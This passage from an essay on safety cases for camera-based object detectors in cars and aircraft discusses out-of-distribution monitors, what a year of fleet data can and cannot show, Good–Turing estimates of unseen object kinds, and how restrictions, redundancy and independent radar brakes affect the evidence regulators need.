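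Dario and colleagues chose a simple OOD monitor to illustrate the idea, and a better one might have detected what it missed. But an average miss rate over these images would still depend largely on the chosen mix of fog, noise and blur.

The success of the model-scope monitor suggests training a monitor on the failures that matter. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for people an object detector misses. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people. Among the images their monitor accepted at a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5%. When three standard OOD methods were used as the monitor instead, it found at most 65.5%.

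This advantage was largest on the kind of data that had supplied the failures the monitor learned from, and most of it disappeared on unfamiliar images. Averaged over six collections, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the figure was 34.2% with the new monitor and 32.8% with the best OOD method. On sketches, two of the OOD methods did better than the monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues claim large margins over OOD methods on these collections as well, but their table does not support that claim.

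### Looking for misses in fleet data

Cheng and colleagues propose recording images from driver-assistance cars for a year, which would give developers OOD inputs from real roads. The population would be everything the fleet records with the same equipment, and developers would test hypotheses about the detector on a sample from it. For example, they might try to reject the hypothesis that the detector accepts more than 5% of snow scenes. They would then combine the confidence from each test with the logical steps of the safety case.

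Recordings from cars on the road are much better evidence than a benchmark, because the cars meet snow, glare and road debris roughly as often as these occur in real driving. Developers can also replay the recordings through a retrained network or a new detector, although a new camera would require new recordings.

A year of driving is too short to test a detector well on rare conditions, though. Suppose 10,000 cars each drive 400 hours a year, or four million hours in total. The fleet will meet a condition that occurs once in a million hours about four times that year. Even if the detector flags all four, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 53%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 independent encounters with no misses, or nearly 15 years with this fleet. Thousands of images from one snowstorm would not shorten the wait, because they are not independent.

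Somebody also has to find the missed detections. Reviewers can use weather records to find recordings with snow, but not to find a kind of object that nobody has thought of. For that, they would have to search a random sample of the recordings, including those that the detector accepted.

If they do, they can at least estimate how often the fleet will meet something new. Suppose they sort 1,000 OOD encounters into kinds, and 80 of the kinds appear only once. The standard Good–Turing estimate then gives an 80/1,000, or 8%, chance that the next OOD encounter will be of an unseen kind. In a cautious safety case, reviewers would count all encounters of unseen kinds as misses. But the estimate holds only while the source of encounters stays the same, and it depends on how finely the reviewers divide them into kinds.

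### Whether partial evidence is enough

Regulators already accept uncertain numbers. EASA notes that failure rates for ordinary aircraft components are often imprecise, and that assessors compensate with conservative estimates. Its standard for machine learning is that the risk should be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system. A regulator who insisted on a proof covering every possible OOD input would have to reject every machine learning system, including any that would save lives.

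Restricting the system's use makes the evidence easier to get. On large aeroplanes, regulators allow failures with "major" effects, a less severe class than "catastrophic", up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this at 99% confidence takes about 460,000 failure-free hours, instead of the 4.6 billion needed for catastrophic failures. Keeping a car on one mapped route in dry daylight lowers its rate of OOD encounters, and the company can measure that rate.

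Redundancy seems to help even more. Suppose two independent systems must both fail before anyone gets hurt, and each fails about once in 32,000 trials. Both will fail together about once in a billion trials, but each system needs only about 146,000 failure-free trials to show with 99% confidence that it meets its own target.

This calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently, which may not be true. Fog can blind two cameras at once, and two networks that learned from the same photographs may misread the same strange object. If just 1% of one system's failures also defeat the other, the joint failure rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, more than 300 times the target. To show by testing alone that the joint rate meets the target, the company would have to run the two systems together for 4.6 billion trials, the same number that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

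Restrictions can also fail. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain. There is also reason to reject the hazard calculation if its miss rate is a guess, because the result looks like a measurement and people will quote it as one.

A regulator can meet this objection and still allow the detector if the safety case assumes that it misses every OOD input. Suppose the car from the first example also has a radar brake that cuts the chance of injury after a miss to one in 100,000. With one OOD encounter every 1,000 hours, the rate of harm is 10⁻⁸ per hour even if the detector never works. The company then has to show that the brake is this reliable, which is easier than proving the detector's miss rate, because it can test the brake with real obstacles and the brake doesn't need to recognise them. Any OOD inputs that the detector catches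 add safety that the case doesn't rely on.

This approach doesn't work for every hazard, since a radar brake doesn't help when a camera misreads a speed limit. If a single missed input could be catastrophic and there is no independent backup, current evidence about miss rates is too weak to support approval.
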